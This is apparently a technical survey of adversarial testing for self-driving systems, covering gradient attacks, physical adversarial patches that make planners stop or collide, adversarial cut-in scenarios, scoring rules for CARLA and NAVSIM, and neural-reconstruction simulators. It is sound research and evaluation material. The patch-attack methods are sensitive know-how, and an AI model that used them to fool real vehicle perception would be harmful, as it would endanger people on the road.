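# Adversarial Driving Scenarios in Simulation and Physical Adversarial Examples for Driving Models

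## What a driving model is and what makes an example adversarial

Adversarial testing of self-driving vehicles deliberately searches for situations in which the driving software fails. Such situations are rare in ordinary traffic, so testers construct them, mostly in simulation, and use an optimisation program to make failure more likely. The program may change how other road users behave, such as when and how sharply a neighbouring car changes lane. It may instead change how something looks, such as a stretch of road, a sign, a billboard or the back of a truck.

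Testers call the vehicle under test the ego vehicle. A driving model is a learned network that turns sensor data into detections, a planned path or control commands. A driving system is the complete software that drives the car, made up of driving models, tracking, planning rules and the controllers for the steering and pedals. Fooling a driving model does not always change how the car drives. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) put patches (bounded printed patterns on a surface in the scene) in front of three openly available driving systems in the simulator CARLA. Patches meant to stop the car worked on all three. Patches meant to steer it changed the direction predicted by the networks of two systems, TCP and NEAT, but the cars kept to their route because the steering controller or GPS-based rules overrode the network.

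### Three kinds of driving system

The traditional design is a chain of modules. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on vehicle perception (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), divides it into perception, planning and control. Perception turns camera images, radar readings and LiDAR (laser distance measurements) into a list of objects. Each camera detection has a box in the image, a label such as "car" and a confidence score. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into objects with a position and a speed. Planning predicts where those objects will go and chooses a path, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake. Each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct, so if detection misses a parked van, the planner may well choose a path through it.

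An end-to-end system replaces most of this chain with one network trained on the driving task itself. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) used a small network with eight layers that takes an image of 800 by 264 pixels and outputs a steering command. Larger systems are rather different, and Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the term "end-to-end" has broadened. UniAD, an influential design, still detects, tracks and maps, but its developers organised these parts around the final plan. Most recent networks output waypoints, which are positions the car should reach over the next few seconds, and a conventional controller follows them.

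The vision-language planner is the newest of the three. It is built around a large model of the kind that answers questions about pictures, and its input can include an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection". *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers hope such models will handle rare situations and explain their decisions better than ordinary end-to-end networks do. Some of these planners produce the path or the control commands directly. In others, the large model sends advice, in words or as a coded intention, to a faster planner that does the driving, because the large model may be too slow to do it.

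### The worst permitted input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen, by search or optimisation, to make a model fail. The general definition comes from image classification. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker looks for

max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ in S.

Here x is the original input, such as a camera image, and y is the correct answer. θ stands for the model's parameters and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. δ is the change to the input, and S is the set of changes the tester permits. The definition covers the change that maximises the loss, or whatever the search can find in its place, but not a fault found by luck. Nearly all the judgement in a test goes into choosing S and L, and any driver will fail if S is broad enough.

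Backpropagation, the procedure also used to train neural networks, takes one backward pass through the network to compute the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel value would affect the loss. Without it, a tester would have to change each value in turn and rerun the model, which for a colour image of 800 by 264 pixels means 633,600 runs for a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the gradient in a one-step attack that moves every pixel value by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

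Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why small changes to the input suffice. Suppose a single unit multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, an attacker who changes every input by ε, matching the sign of its weight, shifts the sum by ε·m·n. With an ε of 8/255 (about 3% of the brightness range), 633,600 inputs and an invented average weight size of 0.001, the sum moves by about 20. Random noise of the same strength would typically move it by 0.025, since most of the changes cancel. Real networks are not single sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

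Mądry and colleagues repeated the step many times, each time pulling the result back into S, a method called projected gradient descent. For each of several test images, they started it from 100,000 random points, and the runs ended at very similar losses. The loss it reaches therefore depends little on the starting point, at least for the small images of digits and objects they used. They could not exclude an isolated input with a much higher loss that gradients never lead to, so a failed search is weaker evidence than a successful one.

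### Changing the pixels and changing the scene

An attacker who adds δ to the image needs access to the data between the camera and the computer. A physical adversarial example doesn't require this access because the attacker changes the scene, with paint, a poster or an object, and the change reaches the model only through the camera. *AD²* (2026) lists interference with the sensor hardware, by sound or electromagnetic waves, as a separate category. For a scene change, the image that the camera would record after the change replaces x + δ in the formula, so the gradient must be backpropagated through a model of the camera as well as the network.

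Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, tested a pixel attack and a scene attack on the same planners with the same loss. The pixel attack could alter every value in the front camera image by up to 8/255, and it took one or two seconds to compute a new change for each image. The scene attack used a single patch for all images, digitally pasted onto a nearby vehicle. The patch could be any colours and took 10 to 15 minutes to compute. For the planner DiffusionDrive, the share of cases in which the planned path led to a collision rose from about 1% to 38.4% with pixel changes and to 13.6% with the patch. Some of that gap comes from using one patch for every scene rather than from the physical setting. Nobody printed the patch, so the 13.6% figure is weak evidence of how well a printed patch would work on a real vehicle.

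### A car that cuts in, a shape on the road

In one test, the ego vehicle is driving in the right-hand lane of a town street when a car in the left lane overtakes and moves in ahead of it. A few numbers describe the manoeuvre: the gap at the moment of the lane change, the other car's speed, and how hard it brakes afterwards. A search adjusts these numbers until the driving system fails. The result is an adversarial scenario, a traffic situation chosen because it makes the system fail. The images show the scene accurately, and the ego vehicle has to notice the car in its way, predict its movement and respond in time.

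The second test has no other car, only a dark shape painted on the asphalt. A human would drive over it. If the ego vehicle swerves, its driving model has mistaken the shape for something else, perhaps a lane edge. The same formula covers both tests, with δ standing for gap and speed in the first and for outline and colour in the second, but S differs greatly. A cut-in has to be a movement that a real car could make, and it should leave the ego vehicle a way to avoid a collision, because an unavoidable collision doesn't reveal a fault in the driving model.

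*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the way out matters. In a quarter of the scenarios of HUGSIM, a simulator built from recordings of real drives, another vehicle steers to hit the ego vehicle. Gao and colleagues replayed the human's original drive, which scored 0.88 out of 1 without inserted vehicles and 0.15 with them. The score dropped because a replay cannot brake in response to the inserted vehicles.

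### Why a moving car is harder to fool than a photograph

*Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Boloor and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons to doubt that attacks on still images carry over to driving. One is that an attack on a photograph only has to succeed once, while a painted shape stays in view for seconds. The shape looks small and flat at first, then large and stretched, and the same paint produces all of these views.

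Fooling a driving model on a single frame has almost no effect on the car's path. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Dirty Road Can Attack* for a lane-centring system, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane. The system lets the steering angle change by at most 0.25° every hundredth of a second. However wrong the output on one frame, the steering turns by at most 1.25° before the next frame arrives, and at 72 km/h the car moves sideways by no more than 0.3 millimetres in that time. To leave a motorway lane, it must move 73.5 centimetres. Sato and colleagues allowed 2.5 seconds for that, the average time a driver needs to react, so the wrong steering has to build up over about fifty frames.

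The other reason is that the network corrects the car's drift. If the shape does push the car to the left, the next images come from a camera further to the left and show the lane off-centre, which normally makes the network steer right. The attack has to overcome that tendency and keep working from positions the car would never have reached without it.

Driving models correct their own errors better in some places than in others. Gao and colleagues released cars 25 metres before a junction with small errors in heading or speed, and the errors had gone 15 metres further on. But turning the car by 4° towards the model's weak side at the junction entry made three models fail 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns that they otherwise passed. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres spoiled 1 run in 176. The study did not test patterns on the road, but its results suggest that a pattern which has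 to overcome many corrections on a straight street might need to cause only a slight deviation at the start of a turn. A comparison run without the pattern is also indispensable, because on one of the simulators four models passed 87–91% of straight stretches but only 33–56% of turns without any attack.

### Open loop and closed loop

A test on recorded data is open loop. The model outputs a path or a steering command, the tester scores it, and the next recorded image follows regardless of the output. In closed loop, the ego vehicle's actions change what its sensors detect next. The model can correct or compound its earlier errors only in closed loop. Errors compound when a small error leads to an unfamiliar view, which leads to a larger error and an even less familiar view.

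Results from the two kinds of test can differ widely. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues found that two models with the same prediction error on recordings can differ dramatically in how well they drive. The problem remained eight years later. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, scores four-second plans that start from recorded frames. Four leading models succeeded on 86–95% of its turns by a strict rule. When Gao and colleagues ran the same models in closed loop, the models passed between 9% and 68% of turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule was looser. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes the gap to compounding errors, recorded road users who do not react, and inputs unlike the training data.

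Open-loop error, measured on recordings, can understate or overstate how much an attack affects driving. Lambertenghi and colleagues applied ordinary, non-adversarial image faults first to recordings and then to the live camera feed of a Volkswagen Passat that the small steering network was driving. An effect like frosted glass caused a mean squared steering error of only 0.23 on the recordings, but on the road the car oversteered and failed at the three highest of five strengths. Simulated raindrops caused an error of 0.80 on the recordings, yet the car completed the course with the raindrops at full strength. One network on one short street is limited evidence for a general rule, but it shows that ranking attacks by open-loop error may put the wrong one first.

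### What the tester can see, and why simulation

A tester with white-box access has the model's parameters and gradients, while one with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Developers testing their own software normally have white-box access, and Bouzidi and colleagues assumed it to measure the strongest attack a defender should plan for. Access can also be partial, as when Wong and colleagues gave their attacker the image network's parameters but not the rules and controllers around it. Those rules and controllers defeated the steering patches.

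Even full access does not give an attacker a gradient for the whole drive. In the lane-centring system that Sato and colleagues studied, the step from detected lane lines to steering angle is generally not differentiable, so they needed a substitute loss based on the shape of the lines. The simulator that Yang and colleagues used shows what happened on a drive but provides no derivative for adjusting the paint. Without a gradient, an attacker has to use trial and error, with one drive per trial. This is practical for a cut-in described by a few numbers, but impractical for a patch with 196,608 colour values, such as the one Bouzidi and colleagues optimised. Yang and colleagues report that an earlier black-box method needed 1,000 simulated drives even to paint a few rectangles on a road.

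The most obvious reason to use simulation is that a search can take a thousand drives, many of which should end in a crash if the search goes well. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls evaluation in real conditions "typically expensive and potentially hazardous". Lambertenghi and colleagues did run closed-loop tests on a public street, but only at 20 km/h, with 119 test runs in a project that took months. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) therefore slightly overstates the problem when it says that safety confines closed-loop testing to simulation. A simulator also lets the tester repeat exactly the same drive with and without the painted shape, which is impossible on a real street. However, the tester has to trust the simulated paint, camera and tyres, and simulators differ a good deal in which of these they get right.

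## Defining the failure, the permitted changes and the score

Before the first simulated drive, the tester has to decide which outcome counts as a failure, what the search can change in the scene, and how much information about the driving system it can use. A tester who makes these decisions after seeing the results can nearly always find some measure by which the attack worked.

### What counts as a failure

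A component-level failure is an error by a single driving model, such as a missed detection or a wrong steering output. A system-level failure is a wrong action by the vehicle, such as a lane departure, a collision or a traffic violation like a missed stop. Each needs a threshold for what counts as a failure. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) sets a strict one for missed pedestrians. If any predicted box overlaps the person even slightly, the attack has failed, because the detector has still detected part of the person. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports the fall in mean average precision, which summarizes a detector's accuracy over a whole dataset. This measure is useful for comparing patches, but it does not show whether the detector missed a particular pedestrian in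 the vehicle's path.

Some tests record failures at both the component and system levels. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) uses patches meant to make a driving model mistake pedestrians for a stop sign. The component-level measure is the number of stop signs the model reports divided by the number of pedestrians it reports. At the system level, the attack succeeds only if the car comes to a complete stop.

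The failure testers count usually differs from the loss the search optimises. For networks that output waypoints, Wong and colleagues designed their stopping patches by minimising the distance between the waypoints and the car, since a plan with every waypoint at the car is a plan to stand still. They then judged the patches by whether the simulated car completed its route. A patch with a good loss value therefore still has to be tested in a drive.

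### What the search may change

For a pattern, the set S of permitted changes is defined by a surface, an area and a number of adjustable values. Yang and colleagues allowed one to five rectangles on a fixed stretch of road. Each had a width, length, sideways offset, rotation and three colour values, so the search adjusted between 7 and 35 numbers. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) restricted patches to existing advertising panels: one square metre on a bus shelter and two on a highway billboard. The shelter patch has 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each, or 786,432 values in total.

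A larger area fills more of the camera image and hides more of the scene, while more values let the search fit the pattern more closely to one particular model. The default patch in *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) covers 20% of the target object, whereas Bouzidi and colleagues scaled theirs to cover half of the box around a nearby vehicle. A detector may miss a half-covered car simply because too little of the car is visible.

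For traffic, S is a list of road users and the limits on how they move. Physics sets the outer limits. To shift sideways by 3.5 metres, roughly one lane, within one second, a car would have to accelerate sideways at 14 m/s² for half the time and decelerate at the same rate for the other half. Ordinary tyres don't have enough grip for that. Over two seconds, the shift takes only 3.5 m/s², which a real driver could manage.

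Traffic law is a narrower limit, and the tester can choose how strictly to apply it. Real drivers run red lights and cut in without signalling, so permitting some violations is reasonable. But the tester should report those runs separately, because a crash with a law-abiding car is stronger evidence against a driving system than a crash with one that ran a red light. In both cases, the crash counts as a failure only if the ego vehicle could have avoided it.

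### What the search may know

"White-box" and "black-box" describe access too coarsely. The black-box search of Fernandez and colleagues used about 6,000 model queries per patch. It tried 20 random directions of change, each forwards and backwards, in each of 150 rounds. An attacker limited to ten queries also has black-box access but would learn very little.

The attacker's knowledge of the location also matters. Wong and colleagues drove each target system through the test location several times and designed the patch on the recorded images. An attacker who chooses a site in advance can reasonably be assumed to do this, but the result is evidence only about that bend and that system. Reports should therefore give the number of queries or drives and state whether the final test took place at the same location as the images used in the search.

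### Success rate and attack gain

The most common score is the attack success rate:

success rate = frames (or runs) with the intended failure ÷ all frames (or runs)

Models also fail without any pattern, especially on distant objects or at oblique angles. Yuan and Zhang therefore subtract those failures:

attack gain = success rate with the pattern − failure rate without it

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign twice and its camera records ten frames each time. The detector misses the sign in seven frames when the sign has a pattern on it, compared with two when it has none. The car stops at the line both times, perhaps because three good frames are enough for the tracker. The attack's success rate is 70%, the attack gain is 50 percentage points, and the system-level failure rate is zero. Reporting only the 70% success rate would be accurate but would mislead most readers about what the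 car did.

*The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) corrects for ordinary failures differently, by counting only frames that the model classifies correctly without the attack and wrongly with it. If the seven frames missed with the pattern include both frames missed without it, five are newly missed and this count also gives 50%. But a pattern can make a sign easier to recognise in some frames. If the detector now finds the sign in one of the two frames it used to miss, and still misses seven in total, six are newly missed and the count rises to 60%. Attack gain stays at 50 points because it subtracts the share of newly recognised frames from the share of newly missed ones.

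A single average can also hide where a pattern works, so Yuan and Zhang report both figures separately for each range of distance and viewing angle.

### Path deviation and infraction points

For attacks on steering, Yang and colleagues compare the car's positions with the pattern, A(1) to A(T), with its positions without it, B(1) to B(T):

deviation = 1/(2T) × Σₜ [ minₛ |A(t) − B(s)| + minₛ |B(t) − A(s)| ]

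The formula takes the distance from every point on one path to the nearest point on the other, does the same in the opposite direction, and averages the results. Both directions are necessary. Say a car normally passes the points 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres along a straight road, but stops at 20 when the pattern is present. Every point of the shortened drive lies on the normal path, so the distances in that direction are all zero. In the other direction, the points at 30 and 40 metres are 10 and 20 metres from the nearest point the car reached. The deviation is 30 ÷ 10, or 3 metres.

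The nearest-point rule largely ignores timing, so a car that brakes hard and then continues along its usual path scores close to zero. Deviation also does not measure harm, since one metre may take the car into an empty part of its lane or into oncoming traffic. Yang and colleagues therefore added the penalty points of the 2019 CARLA challenge: 2 for a lane violation, 6 for hitting a vehicle or a static object, and 9 for hitting a pedestrian. Each run's score is the sum of its points, so an average of 6 could mean one vehicle collision or three lane violations per run. Papers should report the count for each type of infraction as well as the total.

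### The CARLA driving score

The CARLA Leaderboard is a public competition in which driving systems follow set routes through the simulator. Its main measure is

driving score = R × P

where R is the percentage of the route completed and P is a penalty factor that starts at 1. Under CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, the version that Wong and colleagues used, each infraction multiplies P by a factor p. CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* keep those factors and add others, including one for driving much more slowly than nearby traffic. CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, in force since March 2025, replace the product with a sum over the types of infraction, in which n is the number of infractions of each type:

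P = 1 / (1 + Σ c × n)

| Infraction | Factor p (1.0 and 2.0) | Coefficient c (2.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

According to CARLA Leaderboard, the organisers changed the formula because entrants had found that they could score more by ending a run early. For example, under the old product, a system that hits one vehicle in each fifth of its route scores 14.4 if it stops after two fifths and only 7.8 if it finishes. Under the new sum, it scores 16.7 if it stops there and 22.2 if it finishes. Scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

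The choice of penalties also matters within a version. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* gives the example of Hydra-NeXt, a planner that scores 65.9 on a set of CARLA routes when slow driving lowers the score, and 73.9 when speed is reported separately and the time limit is relaxed.

The driving score is a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is. If a patch permanently stops the car after 40% of a route, with no other infraction, the score is 40 under version 1.0. If a patch makes the car hit a pedestrian but the car still finishes the route, the score is 50 under both the old and new formulas. Treating a lower score as a sign of a stronger attack would therefore rank the patch that stops the car above the one that causes the collision. Testers can avoid this by reporting R, P and the list of infractions separately.

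### The NAVSIM planning score

NAVSIM, the benchmark of four-second plans, needs a score that works without running the car in closed loop. A simple motion model moves the ego vehicle along its plan while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. *NAVSIM* (2024) defines the score for each scene as

planning score = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car hits another road user and is at fault, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and otherwise 1.
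- DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area, and otherwise 1.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner could safely cover.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if, at any moment, the car would hit something within a set time at its current speed and heading. *iPad* (2025) gives the limit as one second.
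- C (comfort) is 0 if acceleration or jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, exceeds fixed limits.

According to *FlowR2A* (2026), the car is at fault if it hits something with its front, hits a stopped object, or is struck from the side while straddling lanes or off the drivable area. Suppose an adversarial pattern makes the car brake gently to a standstill on a clear road. The car makes no progress, but every other term can stay at 1, which gives a score of 7/12, or about 0.58. If a recorded car then drives into the back of it, the score does not change because it is not at fault. Ego progress on its own is therefore a better measure of needless stops than the total score.

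Easy scenes can also make a planner look robust. A plan that just holds its speed and heading ignores the cameras, so no pattern can fool it. On unfiltered recordings, it scored 0.79, against 0.91 for the human drivers. After the benchmark's developers removed scenes where the plan scored above 0.8 or the human scored below 0.8, the plan's average fell to 0.22.

The second version of the benchmark adds driving direction (DDC), traffic lights (TLC) and lane keeping (LK), and replaces C with two comfort terms (HC and EC). *Vault* (2026) gives the formula:

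extended score = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

It also waives a penalty wherever the recorded human broke the same rule, so it doesn't count a violation of that rule caused by an attack in that scene. *Vault* lists results from the original evaluation code and from a corrected version, and compares planners only if they were scored with the same version. Both versions of the score are still in use, for instance in *PlanWAM* (2026). As that paper points out, the benchmark averages whole scene scores, so the total can't be calculated from the average subscores.

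*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* compared eight planners and found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the original NAVSIM planning score and the closed-loop driving score in CARLA, but only 0.45 for the collision term alone. The planners were not under attack, and the correlation may well be weaker when they are.

### Controls

Every test needs a control run, which is the same drive without the pattern. Yang and colleagues used only scenarios that the driving model had already completed cleanly, and Wong and colleagues chose their two locations in the same way. This selection doesn't replace the control run, because a system that passes once may fail on the next attempt even without the pattern.

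Testing a random pattern of the same size in the same place shows how much of the effect comes from putting up any poster at all. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* adds plain grey and white patches as controls. Bouzidi and colleagues' results show why the random control is necessary. Over all their recorded drives, random patches "succeeded" 42–55% of the time, depending on the planner, and optimised patches 51–69%. This success rate evidently counts events much milder than a collision, and collision rates distinguish the two kinds of patch much better. For DiffusionDrive, the random patch raised the collision rate by less than one percentage point and the optimised patch by about twelve.

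Bouzidi and colleagues report one drive separately and write that random patches left its collision rates unchanged for all four planners. But their figures for DiffusionDrive show a rise from 16.7% to 25.0%, half the rise that the optimised patch caused. All the percentages for that drive are multiples of one twelfth, so the difference is probably one scene out of twelve.

Repeated runs show whether such a difference could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues averaged ten runs per scenario, each with different random traffic. Wong and colleagues tested the driving system TCP with no patch, a random patch, a patch designed without correcting for the simulator's lighting, and a patch designed with that correction. Only the last stopped the car, and the result was the same in all three trials. If the trials were independent, the patch's true success rate could still be as low as about 37%,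 at 95% confidence.

Frames from one drive are not independent repeats, because a detector that misses a sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next. Fernandez and colleagues took 8 to 12 frames from each run and used a statistical method that accounts for this correlation. *Dynamic Deception* classifies ten whole runs as successes or failures and compares attacks with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that a difference at least this large would arise by chance. If the stop-sign example had consisted of ten separate runs with the pattern and ten without, seven failures against two would give a probability of about 7%, above the usual 5% threshold.

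## Choosing a simulator

Even if a statistical test shows that a result would probably recur in the same simulator, the result may not recur in another, because simulators differ in how they produce camera images and move other traffic. Testers can choose among worlds that artists build in a game engine, recordings of real traffic, scenes reconstructed from such recordings, and video that a neural network generates during the drive.

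Most closed-loop simulators repeat the same cycle, whatever the source of their images. Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, break it into four steps. The simulator renders the camera images for the car's current position, the planner predicts a path, a controller converts the path into a steering angle δ and an acceleration a, and a vehicle model moves the car:

dx/dt = v cos θ,  dy/dt = v sin θ,  dθ/dt = v tan δ / L,  dv/dt = a

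Here x and y give the position, θ the heading, v the speed and L the distance between the axles. The model has no friction, so at 20 m/s, with L at 2.7 metres and the wheels turned by 10°, it produces a sideways acceleration of 26 m/s², far more than ordinary tyres can supply. Ljungbergh and colleagues cap the steering and acceleration, but an emergency swerve that would make a real car skid may still succeed in such a simulator.

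### Worlds built in a game engine

CARLA, the best-known example, represents roads, buildings and cars as meshes of triangles, and each surface has a texture and a material. For every frame, the engine projects the triangles onto the camera image, keeps the nearest surface at each pixel and calculates the pixel's colour from that surface's material and the lights.

The tester can change almost anything, including the weather, the traffic lights and the number of pedestrians. CARLA can also replace a texture during a run, which is how Wong and colleagues inserted their patches. The other vehicles follow driving rules and react to the ego vehicle, but the tester can control some of them differently. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned model to drive the vehicles most likely to conflict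 with the ego vehicle's route, while the driving rules control the rest.

CARLA cannot compute gradients from a rendered image back to a texture, so Wong and colleagues optimised their patches outside the simulator. They used a routine that projected each patch into saved camera images. Such a routine has to match CARLA's rendering closely, including the daytime lighting that washes out a patch's colours.

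The scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) took about 13 minutes each to run on average, so a search with a thousand drives would occupy one machine for nine days. CARLA can behave differently on two runs with identical settings, and it doesn't record how many of the requested vehicles and pedestrians it placed, so some of the difference between a run with a pattern and a run without it may come from the simulator. Test reports should give the CARLA version. Wong and colleagues used 0.9.10 and note that some earlier attacks targeted a driving model written for 0.8.

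LGSVL, later called SVL, was once the main alternative to CARLA. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (2025) counts 12 papers that used it, against 21 for CARLA, and lists it as discontinued. Researchers often paired it with Baidu's driving system Apollo, according to *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025). Anyone repeating those tests now has to keep the old software running or rebuild the scenarios in another simulator.

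### Replaying recorded traffic

nuPlan draws on 1,500 hours of human driving and produces no camera images. The planner receives the positions of lanes, vehicles and pedestrians as data, as if its perception were perfect. This rules out any test of paint or posters, but it makes runs cheap, and the traffic can react. In the set-up of Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, background vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle in front. Pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements, even if the ego vehicle is now in their way.

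NAVSIM, by contrast, uses real camera images, and a tester can paste a pattern into them and compute a gradient through the pasting step and the network. However, each test covers only a single four-second plan, so the tester can learn whether a pattern changes the plan but not whether the car would have recovered a second later.

### Rebuilding a street from photographs

Reconstruction combines real appearance with closed-loop driving. UniSim, an early simulator of this kind, used a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that returns a colour and a density for any point in space. To colour one pixel, the renderer queries the network at many points along the line of sight. UniSim's code is not public. NeuRAD, a public successor, models the sensors more accurately and can also produce LiDAR data, but it is slow. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *HUGSIM*, measured it at 2.6 frames per second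 on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. Their own simulator uses Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as small coloured blobs. With 4.45 million blobs in that comparison, it reached 89 frames per second on the same card.

The reconstruction starts by matching points that appear in several photographs. From the matches, a program estimates where the camera was for each photograph and where the points lie in space, and the points provide the first blobs. Each blob has a centre μ, a size along three axes S, a rotation R, an opacity α and a colour that can vary with the viewing direction. With V = R S Sᵀ Rᵀ describing its shape, its density at a point p is

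G(p) = α · exp(−½ (p − μ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (p − μ)),

which is highest at the centre and fades fastest along the shortest axis.

To render a frame, the program projects the blobs onto the image as soft ellipses and sorts them by distance. The colour of a pixel is

C = Σᵢ cᵢ · aᵢ · (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aᵢ₋₁),

where cᵢ is the colour of the i-th blob from the front and aᵢ is its opacity at that pixel. If the nearest blob is red with an opacity of 0.6 and the next is grey with 0.5, red supplies 60% of the colour, grey supplies half of the remaining 40%, and the blobs behind them share the last 20%.

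During training, the program compares the rendered frame with the real photograph from the same position. It uses the gradient of the difference to move, stretch and recolour each blob, and repeats this until the two images nearly match. Each vehicle that moved during the recording gets its own blobs, positioned relative to it, so a tester can later remove the vehicle or send it along another path.

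Since rendering is differentiable, a tester can in principle backpropagate a driving model's loss through the image to the colours of the blobs on a sign. HUGSIM runs the renderer and the driving system as separate programs that exchange images and waypoints, so the tester would have to join them first.

HUGSIM offers replayed vehicles, vehicles that drive normally and vehicles that try to hit the ego vehicle. The Intelligent Driver Model controls the normal vehicles, but it needs detailed maps, which only the scenes from nuScenes have. In scenes from the other three source datasets, normal vehicles hold a constant speed and do not react. *Latent-WAM++* (2026) reports that the test set has 436 scenarios and that its own planner, trained only on NAVSIM, completed 47% of the route distance on average.

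AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from NVIDIA, is another common choice. According to *OpenLongTail* (2026), AlpaSim checks collisions and lane departures against a ground mesh and a map, and uses the neural reconstruction only for the images. In the challenge track that *Lao Siji* (2026) uses, the other road users follow their recorded paths. *ARGUS* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) tests its planner on AlpaSim, HUGSIM and two newer benchmarks, NavSafe-∞ and Odyssey. A result that holds on several simulators is less likely to depend on the quirks of one renderer.

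### Where reconstructed images break down

A reconstruction can match every photograph and still have the wrong shape. For example, a lane marking may lie 20 metres ahead of the camera, while training has put its blob only 10 metres away, floating above the road on the same line of sight. The image is correct from the recorded position, but if the camera moves two metres to the side, the blob shifts by 11.3° when the real marking would shift by 5.7°. The recording car's other photographs rule out many such errors, but nearly all were taken from the same line along the road. Zhou and colleagues found that lanes bend and tear in views from beside that line.

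One remedy is to force the blobs on each small stretch of road to lie at nearly the same height. This reduced the difference between shifted views and real images from 0.249 to 0.196 on a standard measure, kernel inception distance, but the match with the photographs on the recorded path fell slightly, from 28.0 to 27.4 decibels. A reconstruction chosen for its accuracy on the recorded path may therefore be unsuitable for a test in which the car is supposed to swerve.

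*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) reports that images from NuRec, AlpaSim's standard renderer, deteriorate rapidly as the average distance from the recorded path grows. Its evaluation counts collisions and road departures only while the car is within four metres of that path. A successful attack on steering moves the car to where the images are less reliable, and the distorted lanes may then cause further steering errors. A sensible control is to start the car from the displaced position without the adversarial pattern and see whether it recovers.

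Moving another vehicle exposes parts of it that the recording car's sensors never captured. NeuRAD can mirror the visible side, which works for the bodywork of most cars but would also mirror any lettering. HUGSIM inserts vehicles from a collection of more than 100 photographed from all sides. *RECAST* (Zhao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) generates a complete vehicle from a single view in the recording, and *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) repairs damaged views with a generative model. A generated rear door may be good enough for a cut-in test, but it is a poor surface for testing a printed pattern because the tester does not know how the real door would look.

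A reconstructed car also keeps the lighting of the scene where it was photographed, so a car captured in sunshine looks wrong on a street at dusk. HUGSIM adds a soft shadow under the car, as if the sun were always overhead. *DecoupleGS* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the car's colours to those of nearby blobs and darkens the road beneath it according to the strength of the light. In the paper's tests, ordinary Gaussian splatting slowed from 55 frames per second in the lightest traffic to 12 in the densest, while the paper's compressed vehicles kept the rate at 38.5.

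### The NeuroNCAP experiment

Ljungbergh and colleagues used NeuRAD to stage near-collisions modelled on Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety. They chose 14 of the 150 validation sequences in nuScenes and removed the moving traffic. They then inserted one vehicle that would collide with the ego vehicle after about four seconds if the ego vehicle held its speed and steering. The inserted vehicle stood still in the lane, came head-on in the ego vehicle's lane, or crossed from the side. They ran each scenario 100 times with small random changes to the inserted vehicle's position, angle and speed.

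The experiment tested two end-to-end planners trained on nuScenes, UniAD and VAD. It ran each planner with and without a correction step that UniAD normally uses to push its waypoints away from predicted obstacles. For comparison, it also tested a simple rule that used the planners' own detections and braked for anything less than two seconds ahead and within two metres to either side.

| Planner | Correction step | Stationary vehicle | Head-on | From the side |
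|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | no | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| UniAD | yes (standard) | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD | no (standard) | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| VAD | yes | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
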